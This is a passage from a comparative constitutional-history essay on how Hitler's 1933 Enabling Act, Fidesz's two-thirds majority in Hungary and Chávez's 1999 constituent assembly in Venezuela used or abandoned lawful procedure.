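If the Act's content was lawful, its validity depends on how it was passed. The government kept all 81 Communists out of the Reichstag, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were in custody, in hiding or abroad. Konrad Repgen, also in Morsey's collection, argues that the police could lawfully detain the Communists. The Reichstag Fire Decree had suspended the protection of personal liberty, and a newly elected deputy had no immunity until the Reichstag first met, on 21 March. After that date the Reichstag could have ordered the prisoners' release. But without the Communists, the Nazis alone held 288 of the other 566 seats, enough to block their release. Repgen calls this formally correct, or at least not unconstitutional.

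Even if he is right about the arrests, they did not cancel the Communists' seats. But Göring announced the result as if the Reichstag had only 566 members. The cabinet did not provide a legal basis for excluding the Communists until 31 March, when it issued a law under the Enabling Act itself. Hans Frank, the Nazi lawyer who chaired the Reichstag committee for protecting the rights of parliament, later called the exclusion absolutely unconstitutional and a purely revolutionary act.

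Schneider agrees that the exclusion was illegal, but doubts that it made the vote void. He thinks lawyers in 1933 would have asked only whether two-thirds of the 647 lawful members were present, and 538 were. He reasons similarly about the new rule that allowed Göring to count absent deputies as present. The rule plainly violated Article 76, which referred to people actually in the room, and in Schneider's view the Reichstag abandoned the constitution as soon as it adopted the rule. But Göring never needed to use it, so it didn't change the count. It may still have discouraged a boycott, since any deputies who considered one knew beforehand that Göring could ignore it.

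Schneider also argues that the armed SA and SS men in the hall did not take away the deputies' freedom to decide, because the Social Democrats still voted no. He adds that a law's validity cannot depend on why deputies voted for it, even if Hitler had deceived them.

The courage of the 94 Social Democrats who voted no does not prove that the other 444 deputies were free to do the same. The Social Democrats could expect the Act to pass anyway, while the Centre's deputies had to consider what would happen if their votes defeated it. According to Morsey, the Social Democrat Otto Wels thanked a Centre deputy after the vote for his party's yes, because otherwise "we would not have got out of there". The historian Heinrich August Winkler also thinks a defeat would very probably have led to a bloodbath in or outside the building.

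### What a full house would have changed

Even if all 647 deputies had voted and every Communist and Social Democrat had opposed the act, the 444 yes votes would have been twelve more than the 432 needed.

The margin was narrow. In the Centre's private trial vote, 14 deputies had voted against the Act or abstained. If they had done the same in the public vote, the yes vote would have fallen to 430, two short of the 432 the Act needed. It would then have passed only with the support of both deputies outside the left-wing parties who missed the real vote.

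Deputies could also have tried to defeat the Act by staying away. Article 76 required 432 to attend:

| Parties staying away | Deputies left | Quorum of 432 |
|---|---|---|
| Communists | 566 | met |
| Communists and Social Democrats | 446 | met |
| Both left-wing parties and the Bavarian People's Party | 427 | not met |
| Both left-wing parties and both Catholic parties | 354 | not met |

The left had too few deputies to break the quorum alone, but the 19 deputies of the Bavarian People's Party would have given it enough. If they had all stayed away, Göring would have had to count the absent deputies as present. That probably would not have stopped the government, but the Act would have openly depended on a rule that contradicted the constitution.

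These figures rebut the charge that the Nazis got their two-thirds only by locking up the opposition, but only if everyone else would have voted the same way with the missing deputies present. There is no good reason to assume that, because the deputies voted after weeks of arrests and under a threat that Hitler had repeated that afternoon. If, as Ermakoff argues, each deputy was watching what the others would do, the presence of another 107 certain opponents might have changed some minds in the Centre Party. The vote count also doesn't settle the legal question, since a judge could hold that an assembly with 81 members forcibly excluded was not the elected Reichstag, however large the majority.

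### The upper house

The weakest part of the case for legality is the Reichsrat vote, which Schneider says earlier writers had overlooked. In October 1932, ruling on Papen's takeover of Prussia, the court for constitutional disputes held that a Reich commissioner could not cast a state's votes in the Reichsrat. The chamber existed to give the states a voice independent of the Reich, but a commissioner took his orders from the Reich.

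On 6 February 1933 Hindenburg nevertheless issued a new emergency decree giving Papen control of the Prussian government's votes. Delegates from Bavaria and Baden protested when Papen's representatives took their seats. The deposed Prussian ministers went back to court, but nobody pursued the case after they gave up their offices on 27 March. So when the Reichsrat considered the Enabling Act, Papen controlled 13 votes in defiance of the court's ruling five months earlier, and another commissioner controlled Saxony's seven.

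It took 23 votes to block an amendment, so these 20 fell three short. Schneider did not have the records to establish whether other votes were also improper. They probably were, since the government had also put commissioners into Bavaria, Württemberg, Baden, Hesse and several smaller states. Jasper considers the Reichsrat's consent unconstitutional beyond doubt. This flaw is harder to explain away than those in the Reichstag, because Germany's constitutional court had already settled the point, and recognising it does not require Schmitt's theory of limits or a view about how frightened the deputies were.

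### How the regime broke the Act's own limits

Hitler had assured the Reichstag that he would need the Act in only a limited number of cases, but the cabinet issued 218 laws in 1933 alone. The Reichstag passed only seven more in its remaining years.

Under Article 5, the Act would lapse if another government replaced the present one. When the conservative minister Hugenberg left the cabinet in June 1933, lawyers decided that it was still the same government as long as Hitler was chancellor. This reading suited the regime, but it was not absurd. The enabling act of October 1923 had expressly provided that it would lapse if the cabinet's party composition changed, and the drafters of 1933 left that condition out.

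Arnold Brecht, the official who had represented the deposed Prussian government in the Reichsrat, thought that the cabinet carefully observed the Act's limits for the first two months. This was easy, because it could purge the civil service, dissolve the trade unions and pass special laws against Jews without touching the Reichstag, the Reichsrat or the president. Brecht dates the first clear breaches to July, when the government cancelled the Social Democrats' seats and then banned every party but its own. The Act protected the Reichstag as an institution, and an elected chamber open to only one party is hardly the same institution.

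Legal commentators helped to explain away the Enabling Act's limits. Ulrich Scheuner argued in 1933 that lawyers should interpret them in the light of the new constitutional order. On that reading, the cabinet could take away even the Reichstag's power to legislate. Carl-Hermann Ule tried to define what the cabinet could not do to the Reichstag that same year, but later called the attempt futile.

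It is unclear whether the abolition of the Reichsrat in February 1934 was a further breach. Two weeks earlier the Reichstag had passed another constitutional amendment, the law on the reconstruction of the Reich, which allowed the cabinet to make new constitutional law without any stated limit. A formalist could say that this amendment had replaced the restrictions of 1933, and the Reichsrat even consented to its own abolition. But the Reichstag that passed the amendment contained only Hitler's followers, because of the breaches of the previous July. The same objection applies to the law of August 1934 that merged the presidency with the chancellorship.

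By 1937, when the Act was due to expire, some officials no longer thought the regime needed it. Morsey prints their memos. Franz Medicus of the interior ministry considered an extension unnecessary because the Führer was now the supreme lawmaker. Friedrich Wilhelm Kritzinger of the justice ministry agreed, writing that nobody could seriously maintain that the government still drew its powers from a Reichstag in which the Centre and the democrats had sat. He also warned that asking the Reichstag for a new grant of power would imply that it stood above Hitler. Hitler decided he wanted a Reichstag law anyway and got one within about two weeks. When he extended the Act himself in 1943, he reserved the right to have the Reichstag confirm the extension.

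### Judges and officials

According to Schneider, the Act's greatest effect was to bring the whole body of judges and officials into Hitler's service. He follows Brecht, who believed they would probably have fought for the republic against an open coup. But once the president had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had passed the Act, in their official capacity they saw no choice but to obey.

Most judges seem to have readily accepted the Act as lawful. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that they regarded the government as legitimate and did not understand why the Nazis spoke of a revolution. Erich Schultze, who joined the Nazi party earlier than most of his colleagues on the supreme court, explained that the word referred to Hitler's radically different ideas, not to an overthrow of the existing order. Judges who wanted to question the Act could have cited the defects in its procedure,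 which were public because Göring had read out his figure of 566 members in open session.

This makes it difficult to say how much the Act achieved. The historian Georg May argues that it added little, because Hitler already held power and his government had been legal from the start. Hans-Ulrich Thamer, by contrast, argues that the Act let conservatives who had grown up with formal legal thinking support the regime with a clear conscience. Brecht's claim about an open coup is a guess about something that never happened, but he knew the Prussian civil service from the inside. His claim also fits with how much trouble Hitler took to obtain a vote he said he did not need.

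### The courts after 1945

The Enabling Act's legality was a practical problem for judges after the war. Hundreds of laws, many on mundane subjects, rested on the Act, and if it had been void from the beginning, those laws might have been void too.

In January 1947 a French military tribunal ruled in the case of Heinrich Tillessen, who had murdered the politician Matthias Erzberger in 1921. It held that the Reichstag of March 1933 had been unlawfully composed because the 81 Communists were excluded, and that Hitler's government had not been constitutional. It declared its reasoning binding on German courts. Three months later the higher regional court in Tübingen, in the French zone, accepted that the Act was unconstitutional but kept the laws made under it in force by treating them as customary law, a solution that Schneider calls bold.

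Thoma, who had ridiculed Schmitt's limits before 1933, later conceded that the Act would certainly be invalid by Weimar standards. He thought it had been valid under the law of the Nazi revolution, because the new rulers had in fact secured general obedience. The Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in 1952. It left open whether the Act had been legal and quoted the supreme court's old doctrine that a successful revolution creates new law, which Schmitt had used in 1933.

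Schneider distrusted this reasoning because he thought a fact could not create a law unless the people concerned freely recognised that things ought to be so. He therefore gave great weight to the Reichstag's vote and the president's signature. But his argument then depends on how free the vote was, and that is its most doubtful point.

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on this question in March 1957, in a dispute over whether the 1933 treaty between Hitler's government and the Vatican was still in force. As Morsey's collection records, the Social Democratic lawyer Adolf Arndt argued for the state of Hesse that an act so flagrantly illegal, which had provided the means for the "murder" of law itself, could never create binding law. The federal government replied that the Act had in any case taken effect. The court found that the Act was invalid under the Weimar constitution, but that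 the constitution's rules could no longer decide the matter. It treated the Act as a stage in a revolution that had established a new distribution of powers, which worked inside Germany and which foreign states had recognised. This reasoning is close to Kelsen's account of how a revolutionary order becomes valid. The court held that the treaty was still in force, but the states that Arndt supported won on other grounds.

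## How did Fidesz turn 53 percent of the vote into control of the Hungarian state?

Fidesz, the Hungarian party led by Viktor Orbán, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in the April 2010 election, without the arrests and intimidation of deputies that Hitler's government used to get its two-thirds of the Reichstag. *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (Scheppele 2022) gives one of the harshest accounts of what followed, but accepts that this vote was free and fair. The governing Socialists had presided over a financial collapse, and a leak had revealed that their leader lied to voters about the country's finances in the 2006 campaign. Fidesz had governed from 1998 until it lost the 2002 election and left office, so its return did not look especially dangerous.

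### The rules in 2010

Parliament had a single chamber, which could change any part of the constitution with one two-thirds vote. The politicians who negotiated the transition from communism wanted the threshold to force compromise. Bakó (2022), in *Governing Without Being in Power*, thinks probably none of them expected one party to reach it alone. But they also adopted an electoral system that strongly favoured the largest party. In 1990 the largest party won 43 percent of the seats with 25 percent of the vote, and in 1994 the Socialists won 54 percent of the seats with 33 percent of the vote.

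In 2010 Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally, which has almost no support of its own, won 262 of the 386 seats, four more than they needed to amend the constitution. A strictly proportional system would have given them about 205, enough to govern comfortably but far too few to amend the constitution alone.

An earlier government had tried to guard against such a majority. In 1994 the Socialists and their liberal partners held 72 percent of the seats, and many people feared what former communists might do with them. To reassure the public, the coalition amended the constitution to require four-fifths of parliament to agree before anyone could prepare a new one. In 2010 that meant 309 votes, so Fidesz would have needed 47 from other parties.

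### A constitution passed by one party

Fidesz amended the old constitution twelve times in its first year, and one of the early amendments repealed the four-fifths rule. The coalition of the 1990s had used that rule to protect the constitution but had left it open to repeal by a two-thirds vote of parliament.

The dispute over whether the repeal was lawful resembles the one between Anschütz and Schmitt over the Weimar constitution. On Anschütz's approach, the repeal was valid because it had the required majority. The objection is that a rule designed to restrain a two-thirds majority is useless if that majority can repeal it first. In *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary*, Halmai treats the new constitution as procedurally continuous with the old one, apart from a special provision in parliament's house rules, and notes the four-fifths requirement as a complication. He considers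 the new constitution revolutionary in substance because it replaced a liberal system with an illiberal one.

Hungary had respectable reasons to want a new constitution. The old text had been almost wholly rewritten in 1989 but still formally bore the title of the communist law of 1949, and earlier governments had tried to replace it but lacked the votes. Fidesz drafted the replacement, called the Fundamental Law, in private. The government mailed citizens a simplified questionnaire about it, and parliament debated the text for nine days before the governing parties passed it with their own votes in April 2011. It took effect on 1 January 2012.

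Individual deputies introduced much of the accompanying legislation. A 2010 statute required public consultation on government bills, but not on deputies' bills. *Hungary Parliamentary Elections 6 April 2014* (2014), a report by ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), criticises this practice as a way around the consultation rules.

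Bakó argues that the original Fundamental Law deserved less criticism than it received and that its amendments were worse. Orbán had called the law as rigid as granite, but parliament amended it nine times in its first nine years. The Fourth Amendment, in 2013, was the most important for the balance of power. The Constitutional Court had struck down several laws, including one that made homelessness a crime, and Fidesz used the amendment to put annulled provisions into the constitution. It also barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments and repealed the court's rulings under the old constitution. The court had already declined to review the content of amendments, so the ban changed less than it seemed to. But with its two-thirds majority, the government could now answer any adverse ruling by changing the constitution.

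### Cardinal laws

A cardinal law is a statute that parliament can pass or change only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of all members, which is 133 votes in today's parliament of 199. If 150 members attend, a cardinal law needs only 100 votes.

Fidesz inherited the "two-thirds laws", which Hungary had used since 1990 for subjects on which the parties did not trust one another, such as elections, courts, prosecutors and the media. *Some Constitutional Dimensions of Legislation with Supermajority in an Illiberal Context* (Szentgáli-Tóth, 2025) traces a further problem to the mid-1990s, when the Constitutional Court held that parliament needed a two-thirds vote to amend such laws, even to change a minor provision. Lawyers called this a one-way street, because the area under the two-thirds rule could grow but an ordinary majority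 could not shrink it.

The new constitution kept most of the subjects that already required a supermajority and added others that governments elsewhere settle by ordinary majority, including basic rules on taxation, pensions, family support and the management of state property. It moved a few subjects connected with fundamental rights into ordinary legislation.

The two-thirds requirement did not constrain Fidesz while it had the votes, but it would constrain any successor that lacked them. An opposition alliance that won 110 of the 199 seats could form a government and pass ordinary laws, but with every member present it would need 23 votes from other parties to change the basic pension rules or move the boundary of a single electoral district. Bakó points out that a party that wanted to preserve the need for compromise would have raised the threshold above its own share of seats. Bánkuti,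 Halmai and Scheppele concluded in 2012 that Fidesz had given itself the greatest possible freedom of action while entrenching its policies and its people.

### Officials who outlast a government

The two-thirds majority also let Fidesz choose the heads of supposedly independent institutions without consulting anyone. Their terms are far longer than the four years of a parliament:

| Office | Term in years | Who chooses |
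|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court judges | 12 | two-thirds of parliament |
| President of the State Audit Office | 12 | two-thirds of parliament |
| Prosecutor General | 9 | two-thirds of parliament |
| Elected members of the National Election Commission | 9 | two-thirds of parliament |
| Head of the National Election Office | 9 | president, on the prime minister's proposal |
| Governor of the central bank | 6 | president, on the prime minister's proposal |

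If new election commissioners don't win a two-thirds vote in parliament, the old ones stay. A successor government without a two-thirds majority would therefore have had to agree on replacements with Fidesz or keep the commissioners Fidesz chose.

Bakó (2023), in *National Democracy vs European Rule of Law*, describes how some of these officials used their powers. The president of the State Audit Office came directly from a Fidesz seat in parliament. Before the 2018 election, the office fined the largest opposition party about 2.5 million euros, and the law provided no appeal. The Prosecutor General, also a former Fidesz member, won a second nine-year term in 2019. Under him, investigations into corruption close to Fidesz often ended early. In November 2021, when an opposition victory looked possible, parliament changed the rules so that dismissing him would also require a two-thirds vote.

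The Budget Council and the presidency were the most powerful combination of offices. The three-member council, which includes the central bank governor and the president of the audit office, can veto the budget in certain circumstances. If parliament fails to adopt a budget in the first quarter of the year, the country's president may dissolve parliament. If another party won an election, officials chosen by Fidesz could therefore veto its budget, and a president chosen by Fidesz could then call another election. Fidesz had no reason to use this power while it governed, but its rivals had to plan for it.

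### The courts

Fidesz first changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges. Each party in parliament had previously sent one member to the nominating committee, so the government needed some opposition agreement. In July 2010 Fidesz made the committee reflect the parties' shares of seats, which gave it control. It then raised the number of judges from eleven to fifteen and lengthened their terms. By September 2014 most of the judges had taken office with support from only the governing parties.

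Bakó mentions that former politicians also sit on Germany's constitutional court, and that one of the Fidesz appointees, the former minister István Stumpf, often took positions against the government. The court still became much less of an obstacle to the government. It tended to put off politically delicate cases, such as those on the laws aimed at the Central European University and at civil society groups with foreign funding. The government had also reduced the court's jurisdiction, so that the court could review budget and tax laws only for violations of human dignity and a few other rights.

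A friendly Constitutional Court helped Fidesz even after the party lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015. Fidesz wanted to regulate the price of political posters, but party financing was a cardinal subject, which required a two-thirds vote. It put the new rules into an amendment to an ordinary statute on protecting the landscape, which needed only a simple majority, and the court found no fault with this.

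In the ordinary courts, the government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Hungarian judges rise by seniority, so the oldest held many of the leading posts, and their departure opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies to new appointments. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in November 2012 that the change was unlawful age discrimination, but most of the judges affected had already left. Not every judge became a loyalist. ODIHR's *Hungary Parliamentary Elections 8 April 2018* (2018) describes the lower courts as still relatively free from partisanship, although their independence was eroding. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned fines that the election commission had imposed on groups urging voters to spoil their ballots in a government referendum.

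### The election law of 2011

Fidesz kept the mixed electoral system, in which each voter casts one vote for a district candidate and another for a party list, but changed how both halves worked.

Parliament shrank from 386 seats to 199, with 106 for districts and 93 for national lists. Many Hungarians welcomed a smaller parliament, but the change required redrawing every district, and the government did this without an independent commission. The old districts had been badly unequal, and ODIHR welcomed the new legal limits on district size. The new districts still ranged from about 60,000 to 90,000 voters, and Scheppele reports that the larger ones were in left-wing strongholds. A study by the research institute Political Capital found that if Fidesz and the left won equal numbers of votes on this map, Fidesz would win ten more seats than the left.

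The district boundaries are part of a cardinal law. ODIHR's *Hungary Parliamentary Elections and Referendum 3 April 2022* (2022) records that population changes had pushed some districts beyond the legal limit by 2022. Fidesz broke its own law, which required parliament to redraw them after the 2018 election. The National Election Office sent the justice ministry a proposal, but the government never introduced it. When an opposition deputy did, the Fidesz majority voted it down.

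The next change replaced two rounds of voting in each district with one. Suppose that the Fidesz candidate gets 18,000 votes, the left's candidate 12,000 and the candidate of Jobbik, then a far-right party, 10,000. Nobody has a majority, so the old rules would require a second round, in which supporters of the other parties could combine against Fidesz. Under the new rules, Fidesz wins at once with 45 percent.

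The law then adds extra votes to the party lists. Hungary had long compensated losing parties by adding the votes for their defeated district candidates to their national totals, so the left would receive 12,000 extra list votes in this district and Jobbik 10,000. The new law also compensates the winner. The Fidesz candidate needed only 12,001 votes to beat the left, so the other 5,999 go to the Fidesz list. Compensating losers normally makes a mixed system more proportional, but compensating winners has the opposite effect, because a party gains more list votes the more safely it wins its districts.

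The obvious response for the opposition was to agree on one candidate in each district, but other rules discouraged this. A party could offer a national list only if it also ran candidates in at least 27 districts. The threshold for entering parliament was 5 percent for a single party, but 10 percent for two parties sharing a list and 15 percent for three or more. In 2020 parliament raised the minimum from 27 districts to 71. The stated aim was to stop fake parties, which had registered in large numbers to collect public campaign money. ODIHR acknowledged the problem but thought the figure far too high. Two separate lists now required at least 142 candidates, and there were only 106 districts, so opposition parties had to merge their lists if they wanted to avoid competing with one another in the districts.

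### What the rules were worth in seats

The table gives Fidesz's seat bonus at each election, based on the national list vote. Fidesz's figures include the Christian Democrats. The last column excludes the six seats in 2014, five in 2018 and six in 2022 that Fidesz gained through its winners' surplus votes.

| Election | Votes (percent) | Seats | Seats (percent) | Bonus (points) | Needed for two-thirds | Seats without surplus votes |
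|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 53 | 262 of 386 | 68 | 15 | 258 | (old law) |
| 2014 | 45 | 133 of 199 | 67 | 22 | 133 | 127 |
| 2018 | 49 | 133 of 199 | 67 | 18 | 133 | 128 |
| 2022 | 54 | 135 of 199 | 68 | 14 | 133 | 129 |

Without the surplus votes, Fidesz would have missed two-thirds of the seats in all three elections under the new law, so Scheppele is right that they gave Fidesz its constitutional majority. But in 2014 and 2018 Fidesz had exactly the number of seats it needed, so any rule that gave it even one seat was also decisive, including the rule that let Hungarians abroad vote.

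The surplus votes explain only a small part of the bonus. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 percent of the list vote, which would have given it about 90 seats in a proportional system. It won 133, a bonus of 43. It took 96 district seats, about 48 more than its share of the vote would have earned, and 37 list seats, about five fewer than its share. The whole bonus came from the districts, where the opposition had divided its votes between a left-wing alliance with 26 percent, Jobbik with 20 and a small green party with 5. The list seats reduced the bonus slightly, and would have reduced it more without the surplus votes.

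The government's defenders say that this kind of system rewards whichever party is strongest. XpatLoop's *OSCE Hungary Report Inaccurate Fundamental Rights Center Finds* (2014) quotes a think tank sympathetic to Fidesz as saying that the law benefits "the more popular force" and not a particular group. The think tank added that the governing parties would have won 61 percent of the seats in 2014 under the old law. That is a majority, but less than the two-thirds needed to rewrite the constitution, so by the think tank's own calculation the new law gave the governing parties that power.

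In 2022 six opposition parties, from the left to Jobbik, united behind a single list and joint candidates chosen in primaries. The research institute 21 had estimated that a united opposition would need 3 to 4 percent more votes than Fidesz to win a majority, mainly because of the districts. That handicap could decide a close election, but Fidesz finished 20 points ahead. The alliance received about a million fewer votes than its members had won separately in 2018, and most former Jobbik voters switched to Fidesz. Many Jobbik supporters evidently preferred Fidesz to the left, which casts some doubt on how much the second round would have helped the opposition in earlier elections.

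Scheppele suspects that Fidesz also moved supporters into close districts, using a November 2021 law that let people register at addresses where they did not live. She cites the 157,551 people who registered to vote away from home in 2022. That number is weak evidence, because 108,479 people had registered for absentee voting in 2014. ODIHR found that the law weakened safeguards against manipulation, but that registration in the districts had not grown substantially.

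### Media control and rule by decree

The opposition lost so heavily in 2022 that the campaign matters as much as the voting rules in explaining the result. After 2010 the government withdrew state advertising from critical media and threatened to end its contracts with companies that advertised in them. A new media council controlled by Fidesz could impose ruinous fines. Newspapers were losing money everywhere in those years, so it was hard to tell from abroad why Hungarian ones were failing. Friends of Orbán bought many of the weakened media companies, and state advertising then resumed.

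This arrangement depended on the owners' loyalty. After the 2014 election one of the most important owners, Lajos Simicska, broke with Orbán and turned his outlets against the government. After the 2018 election his companies passed to Orbán loyalists, and pro-government owners donated more than 500 outlets to a single foundation. Scheppele calls the resulting control nearly absolute. In the 2022 campaign public television gave Péter Márki-Zay, the opposition's candidate for prime minister, five minutes on a Wednesday morning to present his programme.

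ODIHR's observers found the media less uniform. In 2018 they found commercial broadcasters on both sides and real debate online, and in 2022 a handful of independent national media remained. In both years they objected mainly that the government paid for "information" campaigns that repeated Fidesz's messages, which gave the party publicly funded advertising that didn't count towards its spending limit. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary’s parliamentary elections* (2026) notes that the limit no longer existed by the April 2026 election.

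In 2020 the government also gained the power to legislate by decree, when it declared a "state of danger" at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its decrees could override statutes and restrict some basic rights. They lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them, but the government's loyal two-thirds majority was unlikely to refuse. The OSCE's parliamentary assembly called the result indefinite rule by decree. The government lifted most restrictions before the 2022 election, but a decree that gave officials more time to answer requests for information stayed in force through the campaign. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger. The government then declared one over the war in Ukraine and repeatedly extended it.

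The comparison with the German Enabling Act has limits. Hungary's parliament kept meeting, opposition deputies kept their seats, and elections took place on time. Orbán also needed decrees less than Hitler did, because his party could already pass any law it wanted. The decrees saved time and spared the government a public debate in which the opposition could have objected.

### What did Hungary become?

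Scheppele calls the Hungary of 2022 an autocracy whose leader rigged elections by legal means. Halmai calls the system a "democradura", a blend of the Spanish words for democracy and dictatorship, rather than a dictatorship, because Fidesz restored neither a one-party state nor a police state. The European Parliament called Hungary an "electoral autocracy" in September 2022. ODIHR, which judges elections and not whole regimes, wrote that year that Hungarian law was an adequate basis for democratic elections, but that the parties had not competed on equal terms. All four accept that the opposition could organise and campaign, and that the government used the state to make an opposition victory unlikely. This is close to what Levitsky and Way mean by competitive authoritarianism.

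The government replied that it had a mandate and had obeyed the law. Orbán told critics in the European Parliament that more than 80 percent of the people who answered his questionnaire wanted a constitution that balanced individual freedom with the interests of the community. A supporter, the lawyer Béla Pokol, compared the new system to the British one, in which the winner takes all. Voters re-elected Fidesz in 2014, 2018 and 2022, the last time with about three million votes, the most it had ever received.

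Fidesz mostly acted within the law. It had the votes for nearly everything it did, and it won them without violence. But it left illegal district boundaries in place, lost several cases in European courts, and did not publish the draft of its 2020 election amendments for comment, though Hungarian law required it. The justice ministry told ODIHR that it saw no need to consult civil society groups because it considered them aligned with the opposition.

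The British comparison is weaker. Halmai objects that Britain has checks of its own, and that Hungary kept a constitutional court but took away the court's power. A British government can also repeal its predecessor's laws with a majority of one, while Hungary's cardinal laws and twelve-year appointments would have denied the next majority the freedom that Fidesz claimed for itself.

Bakó accepts much of the criticism of Orbán but thinks his critics overlook the voters. In her view, most Hungarians put little value on courts and other bodies that limit a majority, partly as a legacy of state socialism, and Fidesz could dismantle them because few people minded. She calls the outcome a "reign of apathy" rather than a tyranny, since even three million votes came from well under half of the 8.2 million eligible voters. Halmai similarly argues that many Hungarians had expected the change of system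 in 1989 to bring Austrian living standards quickly, and cared less about its political institutions.

This helps explain why Fidesz met so little resistance in 2010 and 2011, before its control of the media was complete. It explains less about the later elections, when voters heard mostly one side and some had reason to fear for their jobs. By 2016 about 223,000 people depended on public-works jobs that local mayors could give or withhold. The political scientists Isabel Mares and Lauren Young found that some public-works employees had been threatened with dismissal in 2014 if they did not vote for Fidesz.

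The 2014 result is the hardest to explain by voter approval alone. Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority in parliament even though its total fell from about 2.7 million votes to 2.3 million and its share fell by eight points.

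## How did Venezuela's governments use lawful procedure, and when did they abandon it?

Hugo Chávez, a former lieutenant-colonel who had led a failed coup in February 1992, won the Venezuelan presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote, after promising a constituent assembly. His allies held only about a third of the seats in the Congress elected a month earlier. The constitution of 1961 could be changed by an amendment or a "general reform". Each had to pass both houses of Congress, and then either the state legislatures or a referendum. Neither involved a constituent assembly, so Chávez seemed to need his opponents' consent to create the assembly that would replace them.

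Those opponents were very weak. In *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution-Making Process as an Instrument for Framing the Development*, Allan Brewer-Carías traces the decline of Acción Democrática and COPEI, the two parties that had dominated politics since 1958. Their combined share of the vote fell from 93 percent in 1988 to 36 percent in November 1998 and 11 percent in the presidential election a month later. Brewer-Carías, a constitutional lawyer, won a seat in the constituent assembly as an independent, cast 127 dissenting or negative votes there, and helped lead the campaign against the new constitution. But he agrees that the old system needed rebuilding, and he faults its leaders for defending the status quo when others proposed an assembly in 1992.

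### The rulings of 19 January 1999

Before Chávez took office, the Supreme Court received two requests to interpret the electoral statute, which let a president consult voters on matters of special national importance. Brewer-Carías's *La configuración judicial del proceso constituyente en Venezuela de 1999* quotes the judgments at length and shows that the judges faced two questions. The first was whether the government could hold a referendum on calling a constituent assembly, and the second was whether, if voters approved, the assembly could meet without a prior constitutional amendment. The court answered yes to the first and did not answer the second. Judge Hildegard Rondón de Sansó confirmed this reading in a dissent that October.

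The court described the dilemma fairly. If a constitution alone controls how it may change, the judges wrote, democracy becomes "a mere rhetorical declaration", but if the people may always change it directly, the constitution's supremacy suffers. They leaned towards the people, reasoning that delegating a power does not exhaust it, so the people keep whatever they have not handed to their representatives. Brewer-Carías replies that the people had delegated constitutional reform, because the 1961 constitution specified who had to vote on it. The court also stated that a popular decision would take effect only once the competent bodies had carried it out by the ordinary procedures, which he reads as requiring an amendment passed by Congress.

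Hardly anyone took the rulings that way. He blames the newspapers for announcing that no amendment was needed, but two of the three headlines he quotes said only that the referendum could go ahead, which was correct. Chávez, who had been publicly pressing the court, went further than those headlines in his first decree as president, on 2 February, when he cited the judges as establishing that the constituent power could transform the constitutional order at any time.

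The unanswered question let him avoid both obstacles. He could call a consultative referendum without Congress, and after a clear yes vote, anyone would find it very hard to insist on an amendment that Congress might refuse.

### From the April referendum to the July election

Chávez's decree asked voters to let him alone decide the assembly's composition, procedure, mission and duration. Several people, including Brewer-Carías, sued, and this time the court ruled against him. In March and April it held that voters had to approve those rules themselves. It also held that the assembly would have no "original" constituent power, meaning the unlimited authority of a body that founds a new state.

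On 25 April, 87.75 percent of voters chose to call an assembly, on a turnout of 37.65 percent. About 82 percent approved a second question, on the electoral rules. Brewer-Carías gives only one result, 81.9 percent in favour, which appears to belong to the second question.

The rules set up an assembly of 131 members. Voters in the states and the federal district would elect 104 of them, voters nationwide would elect 24, and indigenous peoples would choose three. Candidates ran as individuals. In a regional constituency, each voter had as many votes as there were seats, and the candidates with the most votes won. In the national constituency, each voter had ten votes for the 24 seats.

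This system favors disciplined voting blocs. Suppose a state has ten seats, and 60 percent of its voters back all ten names on one list. Each of those ten candidates gets 60 percent, no rival can get more than 40, and the list wins every seat. Chávez toured the country presenting his list for each state. For the 24 national seats he put forward only 20 candidates, and he asked supporters in the eastern states to vote for ten of them and those in the western states to vote for the other ten, so that they wasted few votes.

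His candidates won 65.8 percent of the votes on 25 July, on a turnout of 46.3 percent. ConstitutionNet's *Constitutional history* gives their share of the seats as 94 or 95 percent. Brewer-Carías counts 123 winners, which is 94 percent of the 131 seats. But he also reports that the three indigenous members supported the president and only five members opposed him, which makes 126 supporters, or 96 percent.

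The seat bonus was therefore about 30 points, twice what Fidesz got in 2010. A proportional system, which the 1961 constitution required for ordinary elections, would still have given Chávez's side a comfortable majority of about 86 seats. He would have controlled the assembly under either system, but the one used left it with almost no opposition members.

### An assembly above the constitution

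The assembly met on 3 August and at once declared itself an original constituent power, the status the court had denied it in April. It claimed authority to "limit or abolish" the power of any state body. On 12 August it declared all branches of government in reorganisation, and a week later it created a commission with emergency powers over the judiciary. By the end of the month it had issued decrees against Congress, which voters had elected nine months earlier, and against the state legislatures. It had also suspended municipal elections.

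The Supreme Court accepted the assembly's intervention in the judiciary, and one of its judges joined the emergency commission. The court's president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned and predicted the court's end. On 14 October the court upheld the decree against Congress and recognised the assembly as a power above the constitution. Humberto La Roche, who had written the main opinion in January, was among the dissenters. Two months later the assembly replaced the court and dismissed almost all its judges.

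Twenty commissions drafted nearly 800 articles for the new constitution in September. A further commission had two weeks to merge these into one text, and the assembly debated the result for 22 days. Chávez wanted a referendum before the end of the year and got one on 15 December. IFES, a foundation that records election results worldwide, lists 71.78 percent in favour and a turnout of 44 percent.

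The new constitution required committees with members from civil society to nominate the supreme court judges, the electoral council, the prosecutor general, the comptroller and the ombudsman, a reform that many critics of the old parties had wanted. But in the week after the referendum, the assembly appointed all of these officials itself, without the committees. It also closed Congress for good and created a commission to legislate until new elections, although the new constitution provided for no such body. Opponents challenged the decree that made these changes, but the new Supreme Tribunal of Justice, whose members held office under that decree, upheld it.

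In late 2000 the newly elected parliament, the National Assembly, passed a special statute that let it fill the same posts in much the way the old Congress had. The ombudsman sued, but the Tribunal's judges held that the constitutional conditions for their office did not apply to them, because the National Assembly would be "ratifying" rather than "appointing" them.

### May the people always remake their constitution?

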